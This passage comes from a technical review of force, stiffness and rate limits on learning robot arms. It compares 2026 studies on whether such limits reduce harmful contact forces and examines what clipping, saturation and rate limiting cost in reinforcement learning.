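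If the control unit also fails, only the motor's strength limits the force. A joint that can produce 87 Nm presses with 174 N until someone reaches the emergency stop. With a 20 Nm motor, the force would be 40 N even if all the software failed, which is less than the wrapper allowed in normal operation.

### Loose limits or frequent stops

Critics object that the layers hardest to bypass have the least information about the task. A drive measures current and joint angle, which don't show whether the gripper is touching a drawer, a circuit board or a finger. Its limit therefore has to permit the most forceful job the robot will ever do. If opening a stuck drawer takes 60 N, the drive must allow at least 60 N, and it allows the same force when the gripper holds delicate pins. A weak motor is a stricter limit, but it also reduces how much the robot can lift. At half a metre, the 20 Nm joint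 can hold up the example arm's 3 kg tip and a load of only about 1 kg.

Tighter thresholds lead to more stops. In *HiL-ResRL*, a UR5e learning on its own triggered 15 emergency stops in an hour. If each took two minutes to clear, the robot would be idle for half the hour. People interrupted this often tend to raise the threshold or write a script that clears the error, and either response removes part of the protection.

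Supporters of outer layers answer that the drive doesn't need information about the task. They would put tight, task-specific limits in the wrapper or the controller, where engineers can adjust them, and use the lower layers only to contain the damage when those limits fail. In the example above, the force limit in the arm's control unit was three times the wrapper's limit, but it still removed 70% of the force that the policy had commanded.

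Some task knowledge can also be built into limits outside the learning software without giving the policy control over it. Universal Robots' normal and reduced settings let an integrator choose a lower force for certain situations, although two values are few for a policy that handles a drawer one minute and a circuit board the next. The guarded descent in Talwar and colleagues' service adapts better because it responds to each contact as it happens. But it is ordinary workstation software without a certified failure rate, and it protects only when the model calls it.

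## Do the limits reduce harmful forces and motions?

A robot may learn for hours without anything breaking because of its limits, or because the policy is cautious, the task is slow or a person is watching. To isolate the effect of one limit, an experimenter has to switch it off and leave everything else unchanged. The experimenter also has to measure force or damage, because a policy can succeed at a task while pressing far too hard. Tests on a real arm provide better evidence than simulations, which only approximate contact. Four studies from 2026 each meet some, but not all, of these conditions.

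### Dropping the steps that push too hard

*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets a general vision-language model control a robot arm without training on robot data. The model, usually OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads written task instructions and requests camera images, force readings and, if the gripper has touch sensors, touch readings. It then commands a displacement and a duration, such as 5 mm over one second. When plugging in connectors, it made about 23 decisions in a little over six minutes, or one every 16 seconds. This is far too slow to respond to a collision, so the lower-level software has to respond instead.

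This software splits each command into small steps of the setpoint, one every 50 ms on a Rokae arm and one every 20 ms on a Franka. Before each step, it reads the estimated contact force. If the total has reached 50 N, it cancels the command and any others waiting behind it. Otherwise it checks each axis separately. Let $f_i$ be the force on the arm along axis $i$, $\delta p_i$ the next step along that axis and $F_s$ the soft limit, normally 10 N. The software drops the step on that axis if

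$$|f_i| > F_s \quad\text{and}\quad f_i\,\delta p_i < 0$$

The second condition holds when the step would push further into whatever is resisting it. Steps along the surface or away from it still go through, so the arm can slide an eraser across a board while pressing on it. The software never drops rotations. It doesn't make up for dropped movement later, so the setpoint can't jump forward when an obstacle gives way. The model can change the soft limit, and the instructions for connectors specify 20 N while aligning the plug, or 25 N for larger plugs.

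An impedance controller then pulls the arm towards the setpoint. At the Rokae's top speed of 3.5 cm/s, each step is at most 1.75 mm, which adds 1.75 N on the example arm. If a table blocks the tip, the setpoint therefore stops when the force is between 10 and about 12 N. A rigid controller with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m would add 175 N in one step, before the software could check the force again. A soft spring would also be inadequate without the soft limit, because the force from the longest permitted command, 15 cm, would reach 150 N in about four seconds unless the 50 N cutoff ended the command.

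Shan and colleagues tested them by removing both at once in simulation, which left a stiff position controller with no force limit. The table shows the results for ten runs per task in each configuration.

| Simulated task | Successes with safeguards | Successes without | Peak force with safeguards | Peak force without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 8 | 0 | 20.9 N | 86.6 N |
| Wiping a table | 10 | 9 | 9.5 N | 12.1 N |
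| Writing a word | 10 | 10 | 2.0 N | 5.3 N |
| Tipping a box upright | 10 | 6 | 6.4 N | 10.2 N |
| Mean | 95% | 62.5% | 9.7 N | 28.6 N |

The mean peak force almost tripled, but peg insertion accounted for 87% of the increase. On the other three tasks, the mean rose only from 6.0 to 9.2 N. The peg had a clearance of about 0.06 mm on each side, and past a depth of 3 mm it moved only under a sustained push of more than 15 N. The safeguards therefore made the most difference to peak force on a task that required a firm push and precise alignment.

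"Peak force" here is the largest force that a run sustained for at least 0.2 seconds, and each figure is the median of ten runs. This definition excludes brief impacts, such as the 9 ms peak calculated earlier for the example arm on a hard surface. The success rates aren't independent evidence, because a run that held more than 50 N for 0.2 seconds counted as a failure whether or not the peg went in. The median of 86.6 N implies that at least half of the unprotected insertion runs failed this way.

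Shan and colleagues removed the compliance and the soft limit together, so their separate contributions are unknown. The 50 N cutoff can't have been active in the unprotected runs either, given the forces they reached. Another test suggests that the protection came from the software rather than the model's judgment. When they hid the force readings from the model but kept the safeguards, the mean peak was 8.5 N, slightly lower than when the model could see them. Removing the written instructions for each task lowered it further, to 5.6 N, but every insertion and wiping run failed. The peak force can be low simply because the robot never reached the part of the task that needs a firm push.

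In the same benchmark, a safeguard that reacted late did not prevent large forces. CaP-X, a competing system, uses a language model to write blocks of code that move the arm without reading force. Shan and colleagues added a safeguard that made the arm back off once the contact force had stayed above 50 N for 0.2 seconds. This limited how long a large force lasted, but in one version of CaP-X the median peak on a block-stacking task was still 400 N. CaP-X could also move at 25 cm/s, seven times as fast as the Rokae settings allow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

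On the real Rokae arm, the model fully inserted 136 of 150 connectors of 15 types. The median peak force ranged from 15 to 24 N across connectors and averaged 20 N. In 30 further insertions into a real computer, 29 of which succeeded, the average was 23.5 N. Median peaks were 15.5 N for wiping a whiteboard, 10.8 N for writing, 14.2 N for peeling a vegetable and 17.1 N for pivoting an object.

These forces are modest for arms that can press several times harder, but Shan and colleagues didn't run either real arm without the safeguards, and medians don't show the worst trials. The force readings are also estimates and, according to the instructions given to the model, may show a force when the arm is touching nothing.

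### Stiffness and the worst trials

*Compliance for Free* (Guda, Colomé and Torras, 2026) makes the comparison on a real arm, but without switching the limits off. The arm had to wipe a mark off a whiteboard with a rigid eraser. Guda and colleagues wanted the policy to learn stiffness from human demonstrations, which ordinarily don't contain it. For example, a measured force of 10 N could come from a spring of 200 N/m stretched by 5 cm or one of 1,000 N/m stretched by 1 cm.

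They solved this with two coupled arms. The operator moved one arm and, through it, felt the contact forces on the other. The first arm's position showed where the operator was aiming, so they could calculate the stiffness from the force and the gap between the arms.

Guda and colleagues tested five policies that used the same demonstrations and compliant controller, with 24 runs each. They counted a "protective stop" whenever the estimated force peaked above 40 N, so the count is a proxy and does not show whether the arm halted.

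| Policy | Runs above 40 N | Mean peak force | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stiffness of 300 N/m | 6 of 24 | 34.9 N | 33% |
| Fixed stiffness fitted to the demonstrations | 0 of 24 | 21.4 N | 0% |
| Force readings as input, no control over stiffness | 2 of 24 | 32.3 N | 42% |
| Stiffness from a separate output of the network | 0 of 24 | 19.6 N | 21% |
| Stiffness learned jointly with pose | 1 of 24 | 26.3 N | 50% |

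The policy that learned stiffness and pose together did better than the 300 N/m baseline on every measure in the table. But it also used softer springs, with median stiffnesses between 83 and 209 N/m depending on the direction. At the same offset, a spring of 209 N/m pushes 30% less than one of 300 N/m, which is about enough to explain the 25% lower peak force. A lower fixed stiffness might have worked just as well.

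The fitted baseline, with a stiffness of about 150 N/m, is a poor test of this. It never exceeded 40 N, but it removed almost no ink, which Guda and colleagues attribute to a rotational stiffness too low to hold the eraser flat. The counts are also so small that a gap as wide as six runs against one would occur about one time in ten even if both policies were equally likely to exceed 40 N.

*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* comes closer to varying stiffness alone, though only in simulation. Before training any policy, it tested a fixed controller at three gains between 1,400 and 1,700, with 21 trials at each gain and no other changes to the controller. These gains are scaled by the arm's effective mass, so they would correspond to stiffnesses between 4,200 and 5,100 N/m on the example arm. From the lowest gain to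 the highest, the 95th percentile of the peak force rose by 1.30 N, while the median barely moved. Stiffness affected the worst trials more than the typical ones, although with 21 trials the 95th percentile depends on only one or two of them.

The trained policy completed the insertion without exceeding the task's force limit in 85.8% of attempts, averaged over five training runs, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed gain. The policy's mean peak force was 6.69 N, against 7.14 N for the fixed-gain controller. That controller also lacked the policy's learned adjustments to position and speed, so the difference isn't due to the gain alone. Holding the trained policy's gain at the middle of the permitted range reduced success within the force limit by 14.3 percentage points under the hardest conditions (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 26.1 points).

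In the same study, the execution layer enforced only the gain range, so the policy had to learn to respect the force limit through its reward. At 6.5 N, the strictest limit used in training, the policy succeeded within the limit in only 36.9% of runs. In most of the others, it completed the insertion but exceeded the limit. A policy trained without the force limit as an input succeeded within the limit in 3.1% of runs. Giving the policy the limit as an input made it gentler, but an engineer couldn't rely on the learned limit to protect a part that breaks at 6.5 N.

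### Why average force can mislead

Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, gave a policy direct control over force. Fifteen times a second, it chose for each direction whether to command a position or a force. Leaving out the terms for mass and gravity, the control law along one axis is

$$u = \begin{cases} k_f\,(f_d - f) & \text{under force control}\\ k_p\,(x_d - x) - k_d\,\dot x & \text{under position control} \end{cases}$$

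The desired force $f_d$ has a fixed maximum, $f$ is the measured force, and $k_p$, $k_d$ and $k_f$ are gains. So the policy can press a peg down gently while sliding it sideways to find the hole.

Force control would accelerate the arm in free air, so Brown and colleagues added a training signal that teaches the policy to use force control only during contact. Their method, MATCH, also gives credit or blame only to the command that the controller used. The trained policies chose force control in 84% of the steps with contact and 2.9% of those without.

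In simulation, a peg counted as broken when the force on it exceeded 10 N. The table covers 500 trials per method, split evenly over five training runs.

| Method | Pegs broken | Mean force | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | 1.6% | 1.9 N | 95.4% |
| Variable stiffness (VICES) | 1.4% | 2.0 N | 95.2% |
| MATCH | 0.0% | 2.7 N | 97.0% |
| MATCH without the contact signal | 8.2% | 1.7 N | 82.0% |

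The method with the lowest average force broke the most pegs. Pegs break when the force peaks, and a policy that repeatedly touches and releases the surface can produce sharp peaks while keeping the average low. Brown and colleagues saw this in the position-control policies, whereas MATCH applied steady pressure. MATCH broke no pegs in 500 trials, but that doesn't prove it is safe, because the result is compatible with a true breakage rate of up to about 0.6%.

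Brown and colleagues then ran more than 1,600 insertions on a real Franka arm and raised the threshold to 20 N. MATCH applied up to about 30% less force on average than the variable-stiffness policy. Only one peg "broke", and it did so under position control. A break again means that the estimated force crossed the threshold. The estimate is smoothed over roughly 12 ms, so it could miss a shorter spike.

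One break is too few to show which method protects best, but it suggests that all of them were fairly gentle. This is unsurprising, because even the position controller was tuned to be compliant. The team also selected the most successful of five trained policies for each method before the noisier trials, so the results are for good policies rather than average ones.

### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below gives the most weight to how well each comparison isolates the effect of the limit, because a lower force can't be attributed to the limit if the policy also changed. Readers who distrust simulated contact would rank the two real-arm comparisons higher.

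| Evidence, strongest first | Did only the limit change? | What was measured | Real arm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, safeguards removed | Yes, but more than one at once | Force held for 0.2 s | No |
| Constraint-grounded insertion, trials at fixed gains | Yes, over a narrow range | Peak force along one axis | No |
| Guda and colleagues, fixed and learned stiffness | No, the policies differed too | Peak force, runs above 40 N | Yes |
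| Brown and colleagues, hybrid and position control | No, each method had its own policy | Mean force, threshold crossings | Yes |
| Martín-Martín and colleagues, VICES wiping | No, the action space changed | Mean force | No |
| Luo and colleagues, SERL and HIL-SERL | No run without the clip | Controller logs, a computer that still booted | Yes |

Mühlbauer and colleagues ran an unprotected controller into a hard surface, but they measured passivity violations, not contact force, and did not use a learned policy.

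Counts of real protective stops with and without a limit would be more convincing than estimated forces. *HiL-ResRL* compares stop counts across levels of supervision, and Talwar and colleagues never ran their arm without its motion service, so neither offers this comparison.

Researchers have good reasons not to run a real arm without safeguards. The simulated peg insertion held 86.6 N without them, above the 50 N at which the real system cancels a command. Shan and colleagues were already limiting their gripper's force to avoid damaging the membrane of its touch sensor. Simulated collisions damage no hardware, which helps explain why the cleanest comparison comes from a simulator.

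### Objects, robots and people

For objects, the evidence supports the claim that a soft controller combined with a limit based on measured force can greatly reduce the sustained force on a tightly fitting part. The fourfold reduction comes from simulation, and the real connector insertions show only that an arm with these safeguards can do such work at around 20 N. None of the four studies counts broken parts, so the link between lower force and less damage is only a reasonable inference.

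The evidence that limits protect the robot itself is more indirect. An object pushes back on the arm as hard as the arm pushes on it, so a limit that protects a connector should also protect the gripper and gears. But none of the four studies measures wear or repairs. TriFinger ran random motions for a week without breaking, which is better evidence of durability, but its sturdy hardware may explain that result better than its software limits do.

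These studies show very little about whether the limits protect people. Their thresholds of 10, 20, 40 and 50 N suit pegs, tools and robots, and none of the experiments measured contact with a person or a stand-in for one. The clearest result also excludes impacts shorter than 0.2 seconds, such as a moving arm's first contact with a hand.

An experiment on one real arm could settle much of this. A frozen policy would perform the same task with both a compliant controller and a soft force limit, with each one alone, and with neither. The speed limits and an outer cutoff would stay the same throughout, with the cutoff set high enough that it rarely intervenes. The task would use cheap workpieces that break at a known force, and a fast force sensor beneath them would record impacts that the arm's own estimate misses.

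About 50 runs per configuration would usually be enough to detect a true difference as large as the one Guda and colleagues observed (25% of runs above the threshold versus 4%). With runs as short as theirs, that is less than two and a half hours of motion.

The team would then repeat the comparison while policies learn, with several training runs per configuration, because a policy may adapt to a limit by pushing against it or relying on it. To test the risk to people, the team would replace the workpiece with a gauge that yields like a hand and records both force and pressure. The arm would have to strike the gauge at the highest speeds the policy reaches, once with the gauge free to recoil and once with it clamped to the table.

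## What do the limits cost in learning and performance?

Limits that reduce force can also make a task impossible or harder to learn. A robot may become too weak for its task. Clipping can distort the signal that the policy learns from, and the policy may end up stuck at its bounds. A limit that depends on earlier commands can hide information the policy needs. These problems have different remedies, so an engineer whose robot learns slowly has to find out which one is the cause.

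### Too weak for the task

With a spring-like controller, the largest steady force is the stiffness times the largest permitted offset. This limits both the force the robot can exert on an obstacle and the force it can apply to a task, which is why a robot with a low fixed stiffness could not open the door in experiments by Martín-Martín and colleagues.

Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, calculated where this loss begins. They simulated a single joint, a 20 cm rod on a hinge whose tip presses on a slightly soft floor. The policy had to follow a prescribed motion and also press with a prescribed force. It could move the joint's target by up to $\delta_{max}$ = 0.5 rad from the prescribed angle, so at that angle a joint with stiffness $K_p$ could exert at most $K_p\,\delta_{max}$. If the task needs a torque of $\tau_{max}$, the stiffness must satisfy

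$$K_p \ge \frac{\tau_{max}}{\delta_{max}}$$

Pressing with 88 N required about 16 Nm of torque and therefore a joint stiffness of at least 31.7 Nm/rad. The simulations matched this: the typical force error was 37 N with the stiffness fixed at 8 Nm/rad, and about 1 N from 48 Nm/rad upward. The angle error stayed between 9 and 13 degrees throughout, so checking only the motion would not have shown that the joint was too soft.

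Jammot and Özdil also trained policies that could multiply the stiffness by up to 2.7. These kept the force error near 1 N from a starting stiffness of only 16 Nm/rad. When the starting stiffness was 8 Nm/rad, they could reach no more than 22 Nm/rad, which is below the required minimum, and the error rose to 12 N. Adjustable stiffness therefore allows a lower starting stiffness, but only if the policy can still raise it to the required minimum.

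The example arm needs twice the stiffness or twice the offset to pull on the stuck drawer with 60 N instead of 30 N, and either change also doubles the force on an obstacle. The limit therefore has to change with the situation, for instance by allowing more force once the gripper holds the handle.

Stiffness isn't always what limits performance, however. Jammot and Özdil also trained policies to move simulated bodies modelled on 129 people, who had walked, run, jumped and performed three other activities on force plates. With fixed gains, the simulated vertical ground force correlated with the measured force at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.80 when the policy chose its gains. When the fixed stiffness was doubled, the bodies fell less often, but the correlation was still only 0.72. When both feet are on the ground, a policy with fixed gains can shift weight between the legs only by moving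 position targets that it also needs for holding the pose.

Tight limits on damping had a surprising effect. When Jammot and Özdil kept it within 10% of its normal value, the jerkiness of the joint torques rose sixfold. A swinging foot needs much less damping than a leg that supports the body, because a controller that updates every $h$ seconds becomes unstable if the damping exceeds

$$\frac{2I}{h}$$

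where $I$ is the inertia that the joint has to move. For the example arm, the equivalent limit uses its 3 kg mass and is 6,000 N per m/s at 1,000 Hz but only 60 at 10 Hz. The damping of 110 used in earlier examples is harmless in the fast loop. If the controller updated it at only 10 Hz, the damping force would reverse the tip's velocity at every step and make it 2.7 times as large. Extra damping is a safety measure only if the loop that applies it is fast enough.

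### What clipping does to the training signal

Even when the task remains possible, clipping can make it harder to learn. PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods. The network outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a bell curve, and the algorithm draws an action $u$ from it. After seeing the result, it shifts the mean in proportion to

$$A\,\frac{u - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

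where $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which the reward exceeded expectations. Actions that did better than expected pull the mean towards them, and worse ones push it away.

Suppose the permitted range is −1 to 1, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Then 42% of the samples exceed 1, and the robot carries out all of them as 1. Requests for 1.1 and 1.9 produce the same motion and the same reward, but the formula shifts the mean by 0.8$A$ for 1.1 and by 4$A$ for 1.9.

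This can bias the gradient or only make it noisier, depending on which action the training code scores. If the code scores the action that the policy requested, clipping is part of the environment, like a table that stops the arm. Fujita and Maeda (2018) prove in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* that the estimate is then correct on average. It is still noisier than necessary. In the example, the shifts from clipped samples average 1.86$A$ with a standard deviation of 1.14$A$, and this variation carries no information about the task.

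If the code instead stores the clipped action and scores it under the original bell curve, the estimate is biased. The code treats every clipped sample as a request for exactly 1, which shifts the mean by only 0.4$A$. If the full command earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns nothing, the correct average shift is 0.78, but this code gives 0.43, even after subtracting the average reward as policy-gradient methods usually do.

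The mistake is easy to make on a real robot because the log may contain only the commands that reached the motors. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library, avoids it by clipping only the copy of the action that it sends to the robot or simulator. A limit further down the control chain can cause the same error if the training program reads back the applied command and records it as the policy's action. The critic in SAC is less vulnerable to this error because it learns the value of a stored action without using the probability that the policy assigned to it.

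Fujita and Maeda remove the unnecessary noise by giving all samples beyond a bound the same shift. For an upper bound $\beta$, their clipped action policy gradient replaces the usual derivative with

$$\nabla \log P(u \ge \beta)$$

whenever $u$ is at or above $\beta$, and treats the lower bound in the same way. In the example, every clipped sample then shifts the mean by 1.86$A$. The result remains unbiased and can't be noisier than the original. The bounds may depend on the state, so the method also works with a speed limit that tightens near a wall.

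A gradient estimator that removes the noise from clipping was tested on ten simulated tasks, with 50 training runs for each combination of task, algorithm and estimator. The paper's table of results shows that it significantly improved learning on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, a related algorithm that used larger batches, but the paper's text gives three and seven. In longer training on a simulated humanoid, performance averaged over all of training rose by 17% with PPO and 22% with TRPO. In a simpler test problem, the benefit almost disappeared with batches of 100 samples and was also small when few samples crossed the bounds. The noise from clipping therefore usually impairs learning moderately, and a small change to the code removes the noise.

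Two other designs prevent the policy from sampling outside the range at all. Chou, Maturana and Scherer proposed the Beta policy in 2017. It replaces the bell curve with a distribution on a bounded interval, whose density for $x$ between 0 and 1 is proportional to

$$x^{\,p-1}(1-x)^{\,q-1}$$

Fujita and Maeda point out that a Beta policy must become almost deterministic to choose nearly the full command most of the time. A clipped Gaussian policy can do this without reducing its variance, by moving its mean past the bound.

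Tanh squashing keeps the bell curve but executes

$$a = \tanh(u)$$

which never leaves the range from −1 to 1. When the algorithm needs the probability density of the executed action, it must divide the density of $u$ by $1-a^2$ to account for the compression. Squashing makes the bound smooth without removing its effect. At $u = 3$, a change of 0.1 alters the command by only about 0.001, so the policy gets almost no information about whether a smaller command would be better.

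### Why policies settle at their limits

Many trained policies spend most of their time at their limits, switching between the largest positive and negative commands. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain it with a result from optimal control. Suppose the command $a$ affects the rate of change of the state in proportion to its size:

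$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a$$

At each moment, the best action maximises

$$r(s) + p\,\bigl(f(s) + g(s)\,a\bigr) - c(a)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the state, $p$ measures how much a small change in the state is worth for the future, and $c$ is the cost of the action. If actions cost nothing, this expression is a straight line in $a$, so its maximum lies at one end of the permitted range unless the line happens to be flat. A cost proportional to $|a|$ adds zero as a third option. A cost proportional to $a^2$ makes intermediate commands worthwhile.

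Suppose the example arm must move its tip 30 cm as quickly as possible, starting and ending at rest, with the force clipped at 30 N and no damping. The best policy accelerates with 30 N for half the distance and brakes with 30 N for the rest, which takes 0.35 seconds. Using half the force takes 0.49 seconds. Rewarding speed therefore makes the limit the normal operating point, even if the engineer meant it only for rare emergencies.

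Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve in four learning algorithms with a choice between the lowest and highest value of each command. On most tasks in a standard simulated benchmark, these policies did about as well as the unrestricted ones. The unrestricted policies also used mostly extreme commands on several tasks. In a task with a pole on a cart, they used extreme commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to balance it. However, the simulated robots have no gearboxes that could wear out, and Seyde and colleagues warn that switching between extremes can damage real machines.

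Penalising large commands and sudden changes could reduce switching between extreme commands, but on a four-legged robot it also lowered performance on the original task. In tasks with rare rewards, a penalty could stop learning altogether. Policies that sampled actions from a bell curve learned to minimise effort and never found the reward, whereas policies limited to two action values solved the same tasks because every action incurred the same penalty.

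The policy's mean command can also drift far beyond the bounds. If the full command earns the most reward, moving the mean out from 0.9 still raises the expected reward, because more samples then reach the bound of 1. This incentive weakens as the mean moves out, but it never reverses. At a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one sample in 740 falls below 1. If the robot later needs a gentler command, the policy will almost never sample one, so it has little chance to learn that it works better.

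In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found extensive drift in a policy that PPO had trained to walk using a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles. After clipping, 89% of the policy's commands were within 5% of a bound, and in 82% of cases the mean lay outside the permitted range. Without exploration noise, 84% of commands would still have been near a bound. A Beta policy earned slightly more reward with only 15% of its commands near a bound, so the task didn't require extreme commands.

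He and colleagues traced part of the difference to the entropy bonus, an extra reward that many algorithms give for keeping actions random. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a bell curve, it depends on the standard deviation alone, so a bonus calculated before squashing rewards wider spread and does nothing to keep the mean within bounds. After tanh squashing, samples near a bound are packed closely together, which lowers the entropy. The derivative of the bonus with respect to the mean becomes

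$$-2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh u]$$

which pulls positive means down and negative means up.

The table compares the two versions with no bonus, on the walking task and on a task where a simulated dog has to stand. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The last two columns give the reward with exploration noise on and off. The two tasks use different reward scales.

| Task and bonus | Commands near a bound | Reward with noise | Reward without noise |
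|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, entropy before squashing | 71% | 13,829 | 899 |
| Walking, no bonus | 30% | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| Walking, entropy after squashing | 19% | 15,539 | 5,001 |
| Dog, entropy before squashing | 46% | 471 | 496 |
| Dog, no bonus | 24% | 464 | 470 |
| Dog, entropy after squashing | 5% | 594 | 643 |

Measuring entropy after squashing kept the commands furthest from their limits on both tasks, but it didn't produce the highest reward on the walking task. Engineers commonly switch exploration noise off once training ends, so the noise columns matter for deployment. With entropy measured before squashing, the walking policy lost 93% of its reward when the noise was switched off.

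A simple penalty on the mean also reduced saturation. On the dog task, He and colleagues cut the share of commands near a bound to 0.2% with one penalty and 2.5% with another. Both versions earned at least as much reward as the policy with no bonus when exploration noise was on, but the first earned slightly less when it was off (455 against 470). Saturation is therefore partly a side effect of the training code, and engineers can reduce it without loosening the limit. The benefit could be large for learned corrections to an existing controller, since saturated corrections accompanied TD3's failures in the connector experiments of Schoettler and colleagues.

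### Limits with a memory

Unlike a clip, which depends only on the current command, a rate limiter also depends on the command it sent one step earlier. Aljalbout and colleagues found that this kind of limit could greatly impair learning or performance. They studied 13 action spaces. One was joint torque, and the other 12 set a target for joint position, joint velocity, tip position or tip velocity, either directly, relative to the measured state, or relative to the previous target. The relative versions restrict how far the target can move in one step.

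The results come from 250 policies that the researchers trained with PPO in simulation on two tasks, moving the tip of a Franka arm to a goal and pushing a box across a table. To find suitable settings, they had first trained more than 20,000 other policies and tested over 1,500 on the real arm. For each task and action space, they then trained five policies and tested the best three on the real arm.

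In simulation, every action space reached at least 89% success on the reaching task, and all except torque reached at least 86% on the pushing task. The table shows success on the real arm and how often the commands broke a motion constraint.

| Action space | Reaching, real arm | Pushing, real arm | Violations, reaching | Violations, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position, direct | 6% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
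| Joint position, from measured state | 86% | 48% | 14% | 98% |
| Joint position, from previous target | 69% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| Joint velocity, direct | 100% | 90% | 0% | 66% |
| Joint velocity, from measured state | 97% | 88% | 13% | 75% |
| Joint velocity, from previous target | 93% | 96% | 37% | 55% |
| Tip position, direct | 25% | 57% | 26% | 92% |
| Tip position, from measured state | 44% | 55% | 21% | 35% |
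| Tip position, from previous target | 68% | 73% | 13% | 99% |
| Tip velocity, direct | 43% | 73% | 12% | 93% |
| Tip velocity, from measured state | 24% | 61% | 17% | 99% |
| Tip velocity, from previous target | 58% | 74% | 4% | 6% |
| Joint torque | 64% | Not run | 22% | 89% |

Joint velocity control transferred best. Aljalbout and colleagues also report that it had the fewest violations on average in both tasks, but in their own figures tip velocity control had fewer in reaching. Few violations did not ensure success, since control by joint positions set from the previous target almost never broke a constraint but succeeded in only 36% of real pushing trials.

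Part of the performance loss on the real arm may come from limits that were missing during training. For every action space except torque, the real robot's commands passed through a 5 Hz low-pass filter and a rate limiter, and the simulation had neither. Direct joint-position policies broke a constraint at every step, so the real robot could not follow their commands as the simulated one had. Their success rate on the reaching task fell from 100% in simulation to 6% on the real arm.

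The obvious solution is to train with the limiter in place. Aljalbout and colleagues tried this, and learning "deteriorated massively", though they give no figures. They blame the limiter for breaking the Markov property, the assumption that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what happens next. In symbols, the probability of the next state is

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

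and knowing earlier states or actions would not improve the prediction. A simple rate limiter applies

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mathrm{clip}(a_t - y_{t-1},\, -\delta,\, \delta)$$

where $a_t$ is the requested setpoint, $y_t$ the applied one and $\delta$ the largest permitted change. The result depends on $y_{t-1}$. If the policy's observations leave that value out, the state it sees is incomplete.

Suppose $\delta$ is 1 cm and the example arm's tip rests on a table. The applied setpoint may be at the surface or, after a long push, 8 cm below it, but the camera and joint sensors give the same readings in both cases. The policy now requests a setpoint 5 cm above the table. If the applied setpoint was at the surface, it rises to 1 cm above, and the arm begins to lift. If it was 8 cm below, it rises only to 7 cm below, and the arm still presses with 70 N. The same action leads to different results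 because of a difference that is missing from the policy's observations.

The remedy is to let the policy observe $y_{t-1}$. The next applied setpoint then depends only on quantities available to the policy, so the limiter adds no hidden state. The policy needs to observe the applied command rather than the requested one. If it keeps requesting 5 cm above the table, its previous request is the same at every step, while the applied setpoint takes 13 steps to rise from 8 cm below that height. For position commands, the policy needs the last two applied values if acceleration is limited and the last three if jerk is limited. Observing these values doesn't shorten the delay, but the policy can learn to start retreating earlier.

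We can conclude from this argument that the remedy restores the missing information, but not how much it would improve learning. Aljalbout and colleagues report no test that added the previous command to what their policies observed, which was joint positions and velocities, the tip's position, the goal and, for pushing, the box's pose. Seyde and colleagues included the previous action when they penalised changes in action, but didn't compare this with leaving it out.

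Hidden memory may not explain the whole failure. Action spaces that build on the previous target also have a hidden memory, because the policies didn't observe that target. These policies generally learned worst in simulation, as the explanation predicts, but they still reached 86% to 100% success in pushing. Jammot and Özdil's policies chose gains that took effect with a lag of 50 ms, and the listed observations didn't include the lagged values. A lag of up to 50 ms didn't affect performance, whereas 200 ms tripled the jerkiness of the torques, so a short hidden memory may do little harm.

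A rate limiter also reduces exploration. Suppose an untrained policy requests random setpoints anywhere within 10 cm of the centre. Without a limiter, the applied setpoint has a standard deviation of 5.8 cm. With a limit of 1 cm per step, successive requests largely cancel out, and the standard deviation falls to about 2.2 cm. Letting the policy observe the previous command wouldn't restore this variation, but using noise that persists over several steps would. Such noise would also make the robot push against obstacles for longer.

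### When bounds speed up learning

In the same study, limiting how far a joint-position target could move in one step raised success on the real reaching task from 6% to between 69% and 86%. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute good transfer partly to small tracking errors, because differences between the simulated and real controllers matter less if the arm can reach each target within one step. Bounds didn't always help, since the non-relative version of joint velocity did best in reaching. In simulation, bounded steps didn't clearly improve the learning curves either.

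Bounds can also help during training. Liao and colleagues' quadruped policies performed far better when the permitted torque started small and grew. Seyde and colleagues' two-valued policies learned some tasks with rare rewards faster than policies that could use the full range of values, because large movements explored more. That result supports a smaller set of choices but not a smaller range, and exploring with such large movements would be dangerous with a real arm near a table.

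A larger action space can make learning faster. Jammot and Özdil's policies learned fastest when they controlled stiffness and damping as well as position, even though they had to set 45 values instead of 15. The extra outputs made the robot easier to control. With observations delayed by 20 ms, the 45-output policies completed 93.5% of the motion before falling, compared with 65.6% for fixed gains and 3.3% for direct torque.

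Where the limit sits matters as well, as Luo and colleagues argued when they rejected micrometre-sized actions in favour of a clip in the fast loop. No single figure for "the cost of limits" could cover all these cases. An engineer can measure it for one robot and one task by training the same policy without the limit and at several strengths of it, with at least five runs each. Four additional checks would identify the cause of any slowdown:

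- Take a policy that has mastered the task without the limit and continue its training under the limit. If it recovers, the limit doesn't make the task impossible.
- Repeat the training with the clipped action policy gradient. Any improvement is the part of the slowdown that came from noise.
- Count how often the policy's mean lies outside the permitted range.
- Add the last applied command to the observations, and compare this with adding a meaningless input of the same size.

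Without such checks, a lower success rate is hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues added a 0.7 W power limit to an energy budget, the success rate in their simulated maze fell to 62%. The limit may have left too little power to complete the maze, or it may only have made the task harder to learn.

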